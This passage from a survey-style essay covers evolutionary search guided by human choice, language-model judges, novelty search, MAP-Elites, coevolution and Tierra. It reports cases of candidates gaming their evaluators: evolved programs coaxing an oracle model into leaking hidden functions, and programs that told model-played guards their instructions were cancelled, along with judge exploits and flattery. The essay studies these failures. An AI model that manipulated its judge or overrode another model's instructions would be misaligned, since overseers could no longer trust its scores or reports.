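With the user making the final choice, even this mediocre model provides most of the benefit of judging all 200 candidates. Without the user, the result is slightly worse than if the user had picked from ten random candidates without the model. The model is a proxy for the user's judgement, so a search that relies on it alone favours candidates the model overrates, and offspring can inherit the overrated traits. Large-scale preference models carry the same risk, but they learn from far more than 300 judgements.

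Early models of individual taste had disappointing results. One program sorted candidates by predicted rating, which worked well in simulations but did not significantly reduce fatigue in tests with people. GenJam's developers tried to train a neural network to screen out unmusical melodies and found it very difficult. Takagi gives two likely reasons. The models treated every feature as equally important, although eyebrows and mouths affect the impression of a face much more than hair does. They also learned from ratings whose meaning shifted between generations.

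Automatic scores still differ from human opinion, even though models have improved. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a review of work on image generators, notes that researchers have found such differences and that people still need to take part in the evaluation.

### When the best-looking candidate wins

People often choose by appearance when they want something else, and a search can exploit this. If the aim is only to please the person choosing, there is nothing to exploit, because a picture that person likes has succeeded.

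A person catches visible exploits. Anyone choosing the best jumper from Krčah's creatures would have seen the tall ones topple over and picked something else. Small searches are also less likely to produce an exploit. If one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, as in the earlier example, there is only a 26% chance that 300 candidates include one. But nobody looking only at finished pictures or answers would notice a program that kept too much in memory, as the cache programs did.

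In advertising, an appealing design may not be a useful one. Takagi describes web banners that evolved according to how often customers clicked on them. The customers selected banners without knowing it, so fatigue was not a problem. Takagi says the method can produce more attractive banners, which is plausible, but a shop owner wants sales, and a banner that promises a prize could get the most clicks in every generation without selling anything.

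The hearing aids are a more encouraging case. Wearers chose the settings that sounded best to them, and the researchers also measured how well the wearers understood speech. They were more satisfied and understood speech better than with conventional fitting. Measuring understanding was important because a pleasant sound might have made speech less clear.

ChatGPT's flattery and the votes for long, cheerful answers in Chatbot Arena are the strongest evidence that selection by human choice can go wrong. Neither case involved a genetic algorithm, but a user who bred chatbots by picking the most agreeable one on each screen would select for the same qualities.

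### Choosing among generated images

Several projects from 2026 apply the same cycle of showing, picking and varying to modern image generators, although most replace mutation with more deliberate changes. The generators make good pictures from a written prompt, but a user may have an image in mind that they can't put into words.

*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) presents a system for users who have an image in mind but can't get any closer to it by describing it in words. The system shows several images, and the user picks those closest to the imagined one. A statistical method then chooses the next images to try. It can use the whole history of the user's picks, whereas a simple genetic algorithm keeps only the current population.

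In *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (2026), users mark each image as liked or disliked. A model that can interpret pictures lists the features of each image, and the system works out which ones the user seems to prefer and writes them into the next prompt. Users can therefore read and check their own criterion, but it can only include features from a list that experts drew up. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tries to save users' attention by choosing the questions whose answers will reveal most about what they want.

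People who use language models to evolve programs also want more say in the search. *EvoMaestro* (2026) reports on interviews in which users complained that they had plenty of code and scores but couldn't tell which strategies looked promising. They also lacked ways to intervene. When the interviewers suggested letting users merge programs, some liked the idea, but one wondered whether it might "go against the original intent of evolutionary computation". Breeders have always chosen which parents to cross, so the objection applies only if the aim is to imitate nature.

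### Breeding prompts and conversations

The best-known systems that evolve prompts select them using automatic scores, even though prompts are short texts that anybody can read. *EvoPrompt* (2023) describes roulette-wheel selection based on how well each prompt performs on a set of test tasks. *Promptbreeder* (2023) scores each prompt on 100 questions with known answers. A prompt's wording reveals little about how well it works, so a person choosing the parents would have to read the answers each prompt produces. At 100 answers per prompt, 300 prompts would mean reading 30,000 answers.

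*A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a system called PROMST that evolves prompts for multi-step tasks, using both human feedback and a learned model that scores candidates. This is the same shortlist arrangement, so it also depends on how well the model predicts.

The closest thing to evolved dialogue in Takagi's survey is Free Knowledge Exchange, a web forum where people answered questions in ordinary language. Participants combined earlier answers or proposed entirely different ones, and an answer's fitness was the number of people interested in it. Because people did the crossover and mutation as well as the selection, the forum was more like an organized discussion than a machine that learns to talk.

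Breeding a chatbot by hand would take much longer than breeding pictures. A user can compare 15 images at a glance, but has to talk to 15 chatbots one after another and remember how each conversation went. At ten minutes each, talking to 300 candidates would take 50 hours, and the user would be judging each one on a single conversation.

Judging candidates can tire people even when each judgement is quick. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) evolved soft virtual robots to move "adorably" or "weirdly". A model that interprets images chose each parent by comparing two robots, which took about 1,500 comparisons per run of 30 robots and 50 generations. In a smaller experiment, people chose the parents instead. They only partly agreed with the model about individual pairs, but they bred robots with similar shapes and movements.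 They found the repeated judgements noticeably tiring.

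## Using a language model as the judge

A language-model judge is a language model that an experimenter asks to score or compare candidates. A preference model has to be trained on thousands of human choices, but a judge needs only a description, in ordinary words, of what to look for. An experimenter can therefore breed for "interesting" or "well written" without a formula. Nobody has to sit at the screen comparing candidates, which tired the people who bred Miyazaki's robots.

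### From words to a number

The simplest prompt asks for a rating, say from 1 to 10, and the program reads the number from the reply. This scale is coarse, so many candidates tie. A yes-or-no question can give finer scores, because the program can read the probability that the model assigns to each answer. Suppose the prompt asks whether a story is well written, and the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08. The score is the share of "yes" in the total, 0.72/0.80 = 0.9, and a slightly better story might get 0.91.

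A rubric splits a vague criterion into specific ones. For example, the judge checks whether a chart is a scatter plot and whether it has a title, rather than whether it is good. The fitness is the fraction of the k requirements that the candidate meets, (v₁ + … + v_k)/k, where vᵢ is 1 if it meets requirement i and 0 otherwise. Specific questions are easier to answer consistently, but the score doesn't reflect anything missing from the list.

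The judge can also compare two candidates and pick the better one. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), language models are better at this than at rating a single text. Comparisons are enough for tournament selection. However, comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 calls, while scoring each one takes 100. The order in which the judge reads the two candidates can shift its choices by 10 to 15 percentage points, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends asking in both orders and recording a tie if the answers conflict.

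Judges may score the same candidate differently on different calls, because language models choose their words partly at random. Averaging helps. If a share ρ of the variance in single scores comes from lasting differences between candidates, the share for an average of k calls is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model judging charts gave consistent scores across repeated calls (ρ = 0.895), even with its randomness increased. Averaging ten calls raises ρ to 0.988 but does not correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

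### Breeding stories and poems

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) presents QDAIF, an early evolutionary loop that uses a language model as the judge. It sorts texts into a grid by type and keeps the best one in each cell. For stories about a spy and a politician, one axis ran from romance to horror and another from happy to tragic endings.

1. The program draws a text from the grid and puts it in a prompt, and a language model writes a similar one.
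2. Another language model answers questions about the new text's quality and type, and the program converts the probabilities of its answers into scores.
3. The new text takes its place in the grid if the cell is empty or holds a text with a lower quality score.

Other runs evolved opinions about eating vegetables, sorted from positive to negative. In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, rated them from 1 to 10 and sorted them into five genres and five tones. The best ratings for the 25 combinations of genre and tone added up to 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written independently. Much of this advantage came from variety, which GPT-4 had not been asked for when it wrote the independent poems. When the team told GPT-4 which genre and tone to use, it did about as well as the best version of QDAIF.

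The team also had six people, co-authors and colleagues, rate a sample of the stories and opinions without knowing which method had produced them. Two raters put a text in the same category 73% of the time, and the judge's choice matched a rater's just as often. When both raters agreed, the judge's choice matched theirs 82% of the time. The judge was therefore about as good as a person at recognizing a romance or a positive opinion.

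Quality was a harder test.

| How the program produced the texts | Average human rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Fixed examples in the prompt, no selection | 4.1 |
| QDAIF | 3.9 |
| Selection on the judge's quality score alone | 3.5 |
| Same examples in shuffled order, no selection | 3.5 |
| Examples drawn from all earlier texts, no selection | 3.3 |

Each average comes from only about 30 ratings, so the small differences mean little. But the table shows no evidence that selecting on the judge's score alone produced texts people liked better. Across the whole study, human ratings did rise with the judge's score, except among texts that scored above 0.995, where the two were unrelated. The team suspects that the search had found phrasings that raised the judge's score without appealing to people.

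Even so, the judge was much better than a cruder measure. In one comparison, the team scored opinions by how similar their meaning was to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The winning texts came to resemble the phrase. Across four set-ups, people rated these texts 1.9 on average, compared with 3.2 for texts evolved with the judge.

### Checklists and calibrated judges

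Zhao and colleagues built a system in which one language model turns the user's request into a rubric of requirements and another writes candidates. A judge then marks each requirement as met or not and suggests improvements. The better half of the population become parents. Each population had only four candidates and evolved for three rounds.

On a set of 55 software projects, the share of requirements met rose from 48% to 62% over the three rounds, but the number of projects that met every requirement fell from two (3.6%) to one (1.8%). Better partial scores didn't lead to more finished projects, though a difference of one project is not evidence of harm.

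On a test of reasoning and writing, the average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, but the judge agent also gave those scores, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. For charts, the evolved programs scored 60 out of 100, compared with 46 for a single attempt. They scored 54 without the judge's written suggestions, so the suggestions helped as well as the numerical scores.

Zhao and colleagues present this as a move from "computable metrics" to "describable qualities", but their examples support a narrower claim. A programmer could, given time, write code to check whether a chart has a title, and using the judge saves that work. It is much less clear that a list of such checks can capture whether a story is interesting.

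*JET* (2026) describes a way to calibrate the judge before using it. On tasks with known scores, an evolutionary search rewrites the judge's prompts and code to reduce the average error of its predictions. The system chooses the final version using examples kept out of that search, freezes it, and uses it to guide a search on new tasks. Freezing stops the judge from becoming more lenient, but its accuracy on earlier candidates may not carry over to the unusual ones that a long search produces.

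### Three searches for a bijection

Brown, He and colleagues (2025) combined a judge with an exact score in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*. A bijection is a rule that pairs each member of one set with exactly one member of another, with none left over in either set. The team used OpenEvolve, the open-source system from the cache experiment, on three problems about Dyck paths, which are staircase routes between opposite corners of a square grid that never cross the diagonal. A four-by-four grid has 14 of them.

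- The first problem was to match Dyck paths with routes that may cross the diagonal but must avoid every second point on it. Mathematicians know a solution, which one textbook rates as about the hardest exercise one could reasonably set a graduate class.
- The second was to match Dyck paths with orderings of the numbers 1 to n in which no three numbers, adjacent or not, appear in descending order. At least three solutions are known.
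- The third, which is unsolved, was to match Dyck paths with each other so that two measurements of a path, its "area" and its "bounce", change places. The search started from a published rule that covers 8 of the 14 paths.

The evaluator ran each program on every object of a small size and averaged three fractions: the share of the target set that the program produced (surjectivity), the share of its outputs that were distinct (injectivity), and the share of its outputs that belonged to the target set (validity).

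A program can get a perfect score on all three without being useful. It can list both sets and pair their items in order, which shows nothing about how the sets are related. Brown and colleagues therefore had a language-model judge give zero to programs that did this, check whether the code matched its written description, and rate how simple and revealing the rule was. The final score was a weighted average of the automatic score and the judge's scores. The judge's comments went into the prompt for later programs.

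OpenEvolve solved the first problem after 60 rounds. GPT-5 wrote the winning program, and a later run using only GPT-5 also solved the problem. No run solved the second problem, although GPT-5 had solved it when asked directly. The best program reached 13 of the 14 orderings. The models kept using a sorting method that is famous for solving four similar problems but doesn't solve this one.

On the third problem, one program scored nearly perfectly by measuring a path's area and then searching through paths until it found one whose bounce equaled that area. A mathematician would reject this because it searches for a match instead of giving a rule. The judge's instructions included examples of cheating, which had stopped programs from listing both sets, but the team found it hard to anticipate every other trick.

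### Flat scores and an erratic judge

In the run on the first problem, OpenEvolve produced 73 programs that computed 26 different mappings, with only 10 different surjectivity scores. The two sets are the same size, so when every output is valid, surjectivity and injectivity are the same fraction. A program that reaches 12 of 14 targets gets 12/14 on both, whether two pairs of paths each share a target or three paths share one. The 14¹⁴ (about 11 quadrillion) ways to assign 14 targets to 14 paths have only 14 possible scores.

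Brown and colleagues suggest a finer score that would distinguish these kinds of collision. They also suspect that the problem may not suit gradual improvement, because one insight can fix all of a mapping's faults at once.

Brown's judge might have separated the tied programs, but when it scored the same program repeatedly, the results covered the entire possible range. Zhao's judge was far more consistent, probably because it compared charts with a list of requirements, while Brown's had to assess mathematical insight.

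This made it hard to decide how much the judge should count. Suppose its score varies uniformly between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. If the judge counts for a quarter of the total, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.07. An honest program that reaches one more of the 14 targets gains only 0.036, about half as much, so the noise can easily hide the improvement. If the judge counts for 5%, the noise falls to 0.014 and the gain rises to 0.045. But a cheating program with a perfect automatic score then loses at most 0.05 when the judge catches it, which is hardly more than an honest program loses by missing one target.

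Brown and colleagues conclude that language models would be more useful as filters than as scorers. A filter only decides whether a program stays, and the exact score ranks those that remain, so a lucky verdict can't rank a program above a better one. *EvilGenie* (2025) offers some support. On programming-contest problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged only one program as cheating and, as far as the researchers know, caught every program that cheated. Others have had less success with larger collections of code.

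However, a search that uses a filter still needs another way to rank candidates. In a further experiment, Brown and colleagues looked for families of objects that a given formula counts. A computer could check the counts, but the judge couldn't reliably distinguish meaningful families from meaningless ones. Many programs came with long, promising descriptions that turned out to be nonsense when someone tried to construct an example. Conversation is even harder because there is no count to check. A filter could remove rude or false replies, but the search would still need a way to choose among the rest.

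### When candidates can talk to the evaluator

A judge reads text that the candidates produce, so the text can influence the judge. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this problem in two experiments where AlphaEvolve's programs exchanged messages with language models during evaluation.

In the first experiment, each program had to guess hidden mathematical functions and earned 1,000 units for each correct guess. It could spend 1 unit to look up a function's value at one point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function. The game ended after five wrong guesses. The team tested each program on about a hundred functions so that a program suited to only a few of them could not win by luck. This took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the team could afford only a very cheap model.

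At first the programs sent the oracle sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. They passed its answers to another language model, which wrote code to find the exact formula. Later programs used wording that sometimes led the oracle to mention the function in its reply, although it had been instructed not to. For example, the reply might be that it was easy to decide whether 1/(x + 6) was periodic. From then on, selection favoured the programs that extracted the answer fastest.

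The team then restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the cheap model was often wrong about complicated functions. The evolved programs still beat programs that could only look up values, but they were less reliable than the team had hoped.

The second experiment was a puzzle with three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. A program could ask three guards a total of two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only when asked about the prize behind Door A. Cheap language models played the guards. A program's fitness was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Opening a door at random would win $70 on average.

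AlphaEvolve soon found a perfect strategy, which was to ask a guard what it would say if asked where the $110 was. The liar has to lie about its own lie, so even its answer is true. With competent guards this would win $110 every time, but the program averaged $83 because the models playing the guards often failed to follow the nested question.

Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's later programs used various pretexts to get the guards to abandon their roles, which brought in $96, then $98, then $103. The full $110 came from a message that claimed to cancel the guards' instructions and ordered them to tell the truth.

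These guards' errors added noise to the score and also rewarded manipulation. If the guards had followed the rules reliably, the honest strategy would have won $110 and manipulation would have gained nothing. The manipulation is also hard to spot from the score, because $110 is what the honest strategy deserves. A mathematical limit like the one for packing circles would not have flagged it, so somebody had to read the questions. A chatbot bred against a judge could find similar tricks, since the judge reads whatever the chatbot writes.

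### Biases that offspring inherit

Judges' scores also depend on things they were not asked to assess. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives typical bias sizes of 5% to 15% for the order of the candidates, 10% to 20% for length, and 10% to 25% for favouring texts by the judge's own family of models. It adds that judges favour a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

These figures hide large differences between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges and found that most preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. When the longer answer really was more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time, so preferring a longer answer is not always a mistake. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that making an answer wordier without changing its meaning affected models that judge both images and text more than a change of order did.

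A judge's favouritism towards its own writing is harder to measure. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may rate its own text higher because the text is better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge who wrote a text can also push its verdict in either direction.

In an evolutionary search, randomising the order of candidates turns a judge's bias towards the first or last one into noise, which offspring don't inherit. But long or confident texts tend to have long or confident offspring, so the effects of a bias towards those traits build up over generations. A bias towards text from the judge's own model family does little harm if a single model writes every candidate, because it affects them all equally. If several models write the mutations, this bias can fill the population with text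 from that family.

### Training against a judge

Developers have the same problem when they train language models on tasks without checkable answers. *AgentEvolver* (2025) describes a system that invents practice tasks for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps). Nobody has written correct solutions for these tasks, so a language-model judge supplies the reward. The judge's rubric gives an immediate zero for certain kinds of bad behaviour unless the agent had a clear reason. The judge checks correctness by comparing the agent's work with a solution the system found while exploring.

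A reference solution makes the judge's task easier, but it can contain the system's own mistakes. In conversation, comparing answers with a reference would share the main weakness of word-overlap scores, although a language model can at least recognize the same advice in different words.

GPT-5's results on *EvilGenie* suggest that stronger judges can nearly close the gap when cheating is easy to define. But a stronger model may also write better exploits, as in the circle-packing experiments, so the judge's ability matters both in absolute terms and relative to the candidates.

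Better judging may also not be enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. They completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers firmly rejected the results, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

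The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI feedback raised many of the faults that human experts later found. The judge could therefore detect failure, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to weak results and continuing with the same unpromising approach.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that models do so well at programming and mathematics because training by trial and error works best where a computer can check each result. Progress is slower in writing and advice, where there is no such clear signal.

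Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three of them worked on. The experiment did find a gap, and a repeat of one of its two projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results. But two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. An experiment at one point in time also can't show that the gap is growing.

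Figures from OpenAI support the opposite view. In November 2026, *Research acceleration* reported how often agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These were real research tasks rather than automatically scored benchmarks.

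According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks, 43% of research infrastructure tasks, and 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models. A computer can test such software much more easily than it can judge whether an explanation is clear, so something other than how easily work can be checked must also affect success.

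A task of a few hours inside a project that people have planned is much less open than a six-day research question, so OpenAI's figures do not directly answer Kapoor and colleagues. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same figures, also repeats OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. It adds that OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than the models at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. One researcher felt better than the models at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

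## Searching without a stated goal

When a person picks the parents or a language model judges the candidates, selection still depends on some assessment of which candidate is better. Some researchers have stopped selecting for the goal at all, mainly because a search can miss even a well-defined goal by selecting whatever looks closest to it.

### Goals that point the wrong way

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To escape, you must first push your fingers further in. A search that scored each move by how far the fingers had come out would reject this necessary step.

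Lehman and Stanley call such a measure deceptive. The intermediate steps toward a solution, which they call stepping stones, may not resemble the solution, so these steps score low and selection removes them. Deception differs from an exploit in that the highest score may still belong to a real solution, but the search never reaches it. Finer partial credit doesn't help if it rewards steps in the wrong direction.

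The usual remedy is to set a series of easier tasks that lead up to the hard one. That works if the designer knows the intermediate steps in advance, which is unlikely for an ambitious goal.

### Novelty search

Novelty search rewards behaviour unlike what the search has seen before. It changes only how a genetic algorithm scores its candidates.

1. Run each candidate and record a description of its behaviour, such as where a robot ended up.
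2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours.
3. Use the average distance to those k behaviours as the candidate's score.
4. Add the behaviour to the archive if the score exceeds a threshold.
5. Select the highest scorers as parents, and vary them as usual.

In symbols, the score of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)],

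where μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour. The program also checks whether each candidate has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

Suppose a robot starts at position 0 in a corridor. The goal is 4 metres to the right, but a wall blocks the way at 3 metres, and the only way round it begins at a door 5 metres to the left. Earlier robots stopped at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3. Two new robots stop at 2.5 and −2, and k is 2.

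| Robot stops at | Distance to the goal | Distances to the two nearest behaviours | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 6 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 |

Selection for closeness to the goal favours the first robot, which is stuck near the wall, while novelty search favours the second. Once −2 is in the archive, another robot that stops there scores only 1, while one that reaches −4 scores 3. The search therefore moves towards the door, although the door's position is not part of the score.

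### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in two mazes. An evolved neural network steered each robot, using sensors that detected the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, measured by straight-line distance. Novelty search compared the robots' final positions by the squared distance between them. A control version assigned scores at random. All three used the same evolutionary program and settings, and could evaluate up to 250,000 robots per run.

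| Basis for selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while search that scored closeness to the goal needed 56,334. The hard maze has dead ends near the goal, and there scoring closeness was no more useful than scoring at random.

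The comparison depends on using straight-line distance as the score. A score based on the length of the remaining route through the maze would not have rewarded dead ends. The experiment therefore shows only that novelty can beat a plausible but misleading measure of progress. But measuring the remaining route requires a map of the maze, and nobody has an equivalent map for most ambitious problems.

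Lehman and Stanley also evolved two-legged robots to walk, running each method 50 times. Novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for selection on distance. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from selection on distance travelled 6.8 metres. Selection on distance can favour a robot that falls forward a long way, like Sims's towers. Novelty search also rewards falling, but only while it keeps finding new ways to fall.

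### Choosing what counts as different

Novelty search still needs a formula for difference, though it has none for success. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position because the task was to reach a place, so their knowledge of the goal influenced the measure. When they described robots by their distance from the goal instead, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. That description treats robots in opposite corners as identical if they are equally far from the goal.

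They had expected critics to say that a detailed description would give the search too many possible behaviours to explore. They tested this by recording each robot's position at 200 moments, which gave 400 numbers per robot, and found no significant loss of performance. They then removed two of the maze's outer walls, so robots could wander into empty space and keep stopping in new places without any skill at getting through a maze. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs, and goal-based search in 2. Novelty search can therefore fail when the space of behaviours is large, but this depends on how easily candidates can find pointless novelty rather than on how many numbers describe them.

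Pointless novelty is very easy to find in conversation, because a program that strings words together at random will hardly ever repeat itself. Measuring difference by word overlap would make things worse. Suppose the archive contains "I would call her" and distance is defined as 1 minus the BLEU-2 score. The opposite advice, "I would not call her", is then only 0.37 away, while "Give your sister a ring", which is the same advice in new words, is at the maximum distance of 1. The search would treat the rewording as more original than the opposite advice.

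Lehman and Stanley don't say that novelty search is better in general, and they acknowledge that behaviour is hard to define in some fields. They argue that in many practical tasks the world limits what a candidate can do. A two-legged robot, for example, can move only in ways that its body and the laws of physics allow. Their neural networks also started small and grew, so the search tended to try simple behaviours before chaotic ones. In the maze without outer walls, having a goal hardly helped either.

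For less constrained tasks, they suggest letting only candidates that meet a minimum standard reproduce, and selecting for novelty among those. A chatbot, for example, might have to write grammatical replies that stay on the subject. That standard would exclude the random strings, but both pieces of advice about the sister would meet it.

### The best of each kind

MAP-Elites combines variety with quality by keeping the best candidate of each kind. The user supplies two functions (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*). The function f(x) measures performance, such as a robot's speed, and b(x) measures features the user finds interesting, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid.

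1. Generate some random candidates and put each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
2. Choose an occupied cell at random and make a varied copy of its occupant.
3. Measure the offspring's features and performance.
4. Put it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or the occupant performs worse.
5. Return to step 2.

A slow, tall robot can survive in this grid even if a short one is six times as fast, because the two never compete. The tall robot may also have a short descendant that is faster than the existing short one. Mouret and Clune suggest that such moves between cells help explain why MAP-Elites often finds a better overall winner than a search for the single best candidate, though they describe their experiments as preliminary.

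The method needs a fitness function as much as an ordinary genetic algorithm does, because f determines which solution each cell keeps. The grid can limit an exploit to the cells that match its features, but its offspring may have other features and take over more cells. A search of this type produced the stories about a spy and a politician, using a language model to assign both the quality scores and the positions in the grid.

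When each feature is divided into ten ranges, adding a feature multiplies the number of cells by ten, so six features produce a million. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that MAP-Elites requires many fitness evaluations, which makes it a poor match for human judges. It works well with automatic scoring, and *MadEvolve* (2026) describes it as a core component of AlphaEvolve and similar systems.

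### Candidates that test each other

In coevolution, fitness depends on how well a candidate does against other evolving candidates. A chess program might earn a point for each opponent it beats. Nobody has to score its moves, and the opponents become harder to beat as they evolve.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) looked for short sorting networks, fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if necessary. The best known network for 16 numbers had 60 steps. Hillis started the search with the first 32 steps that most of the best networks share, and scored each candidate by the percentage of test lists it sorted correctly. With populations of 65,536 networks and up to 5,000 generations, the best network it found had 65 steps. The populations tended to get stuck, and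 most of the tests soon became too easy to separate good networks from better ones.

Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists and scored a point for every list its opponent failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, tests that revealed the flaw multiplied. The best network now had 61 steps. Hillis reports that these runs were consistently better and faster but doesn't say how many there were.

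Success was easy to define here because anyone can check whether a list is in order. A network that sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones will sort any list of 16 items, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough to prove that it works. Coevolution was needed only to find the most informative tests. Evolving questions could expose a chatbot's weaknesses in the same way, but somebody would still have to decide which answers were bad.

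### Winning without getting better

*Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) describes three common ways coevolution fails. Populations may cycle through the same strategies, specialize in beating their current opponents, or become so unequal that contests between them no longer provide information.

A population can keep returning to the same strategies when those strategies beat each other in a loop, as the three melodies did in the earlier vote. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, say that such a population "chases its own tail".

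Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge demonstrate the problem of unequal opponents with a simple game. Each candidate is a string of 100 binary digits, and the string with more ones wins. Two populations of 25 play against each other. If mutation is equally likely to write a one or a zero, both populations climb to 100 ones. But if mutation writes ones 75% of the time in one population and 25% in the other, the first pulls ahead until its members win every game. Selection then has no differences in score to act on, and mutation alone pushes the populations towards 75 and 25 ones. The stronger population could fall from 90 ones to 75 while its members still won every game.

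One remedy is to keep the best candidate from every generation and test new candidates against these past winners, so that a population can't lose old skills unnoticed. Another is to stop rewarding total victory. If a candidate wins a fraction x of its games, its fitness becomes

2x/v − x²/v²,

where v is a setting between 0.5 and 1. With v = 0.5, a candidate that wins half its games gets the maximum fitness of 1, and one that wins them all gets 0. This keeps the weaker population in the game, but the right value of v depends on how unequal the two sides are. Later methods adjust v automatically.

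### Survival in place of a score

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to simulate evolution without a fitness score. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he objected that organisms in most simulations "are not free to invent their own fitness functions". His alternative was Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time.

Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a system that starts with one program of 80 instructions. The program only copies itself, into a memory that holds 60,000 instructions, and random errors change some of the copies. When the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that make many errors are deleted sooner.

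This produced an ecology that Ray had not designed. Parasites evolved that were only 45 instructions long. They lacked the code for copying, so they ran their neighbours' code instead. Some hosts became immune, and new parasites evolved that got round the immunity. Other programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

Although Tierra has no fitness function, its rules still favour some programs over others. Ray could make the processor time a program received each turn proportional to its size raised to some power. If every program gets the same time, one with half as many instructions can copy itself about twice as fast. *Evolving Parallel Computation* reports that under roughly equal time, self-sufficient programs shrank from about 80 bytes to as few as 22. When Ray's settings favoured large programs, one run produced programs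 with more than 23,000 instructions. Changing the exponent reversed the direction of evolution, much as replacing x² with (31 − x)² did in the first example.

Even when Tierra's settings favoured neither large nor small programs, long periods passed with little change, one of them lasting 1.44 billion instructions. Lehman and Stanley say that it is hard to keep Tierra, or any similar system, producing novelty.

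A designer who wants a particular result must also invent a world in which that result helps programs survive. Tierra's programs became good at copying because copying was how they survived. Conversation could evolve in such a world if it helped programs survive, as it presumably helped our ancestors.

### What Picbreeder's users found

Stanley helped create Picbreeder, and he and Lehman see it as evidence that people make discoveries by not aiming for them. For example, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) shows that the published ancestors of a picture of a car include a frog, an eye and a face. Someone who wanted a car and always chose the most car-like image would have had no reason to keep the face.

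Earle and colleagues also cite an experiment in which evolution failed to reproduce known Picbreeder images when closeness to the target was the only measure. It did better when variety was also rewarded. In another experiment, however, using calculus to adjust a network of fixed structure reproduced such images well. A stated target is therefore not always a hindrance, and the earlier failure was partly due to the search method. Stanley and Lehman could answer that somebody had to discover the images before anyone could use them as targets.

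Picbreeder also relied on human judgement. Its users had no common goal, but on every screen they chose the images they found interesting. An automatic version needs another way to choose images.

### Asking a model what is interesting

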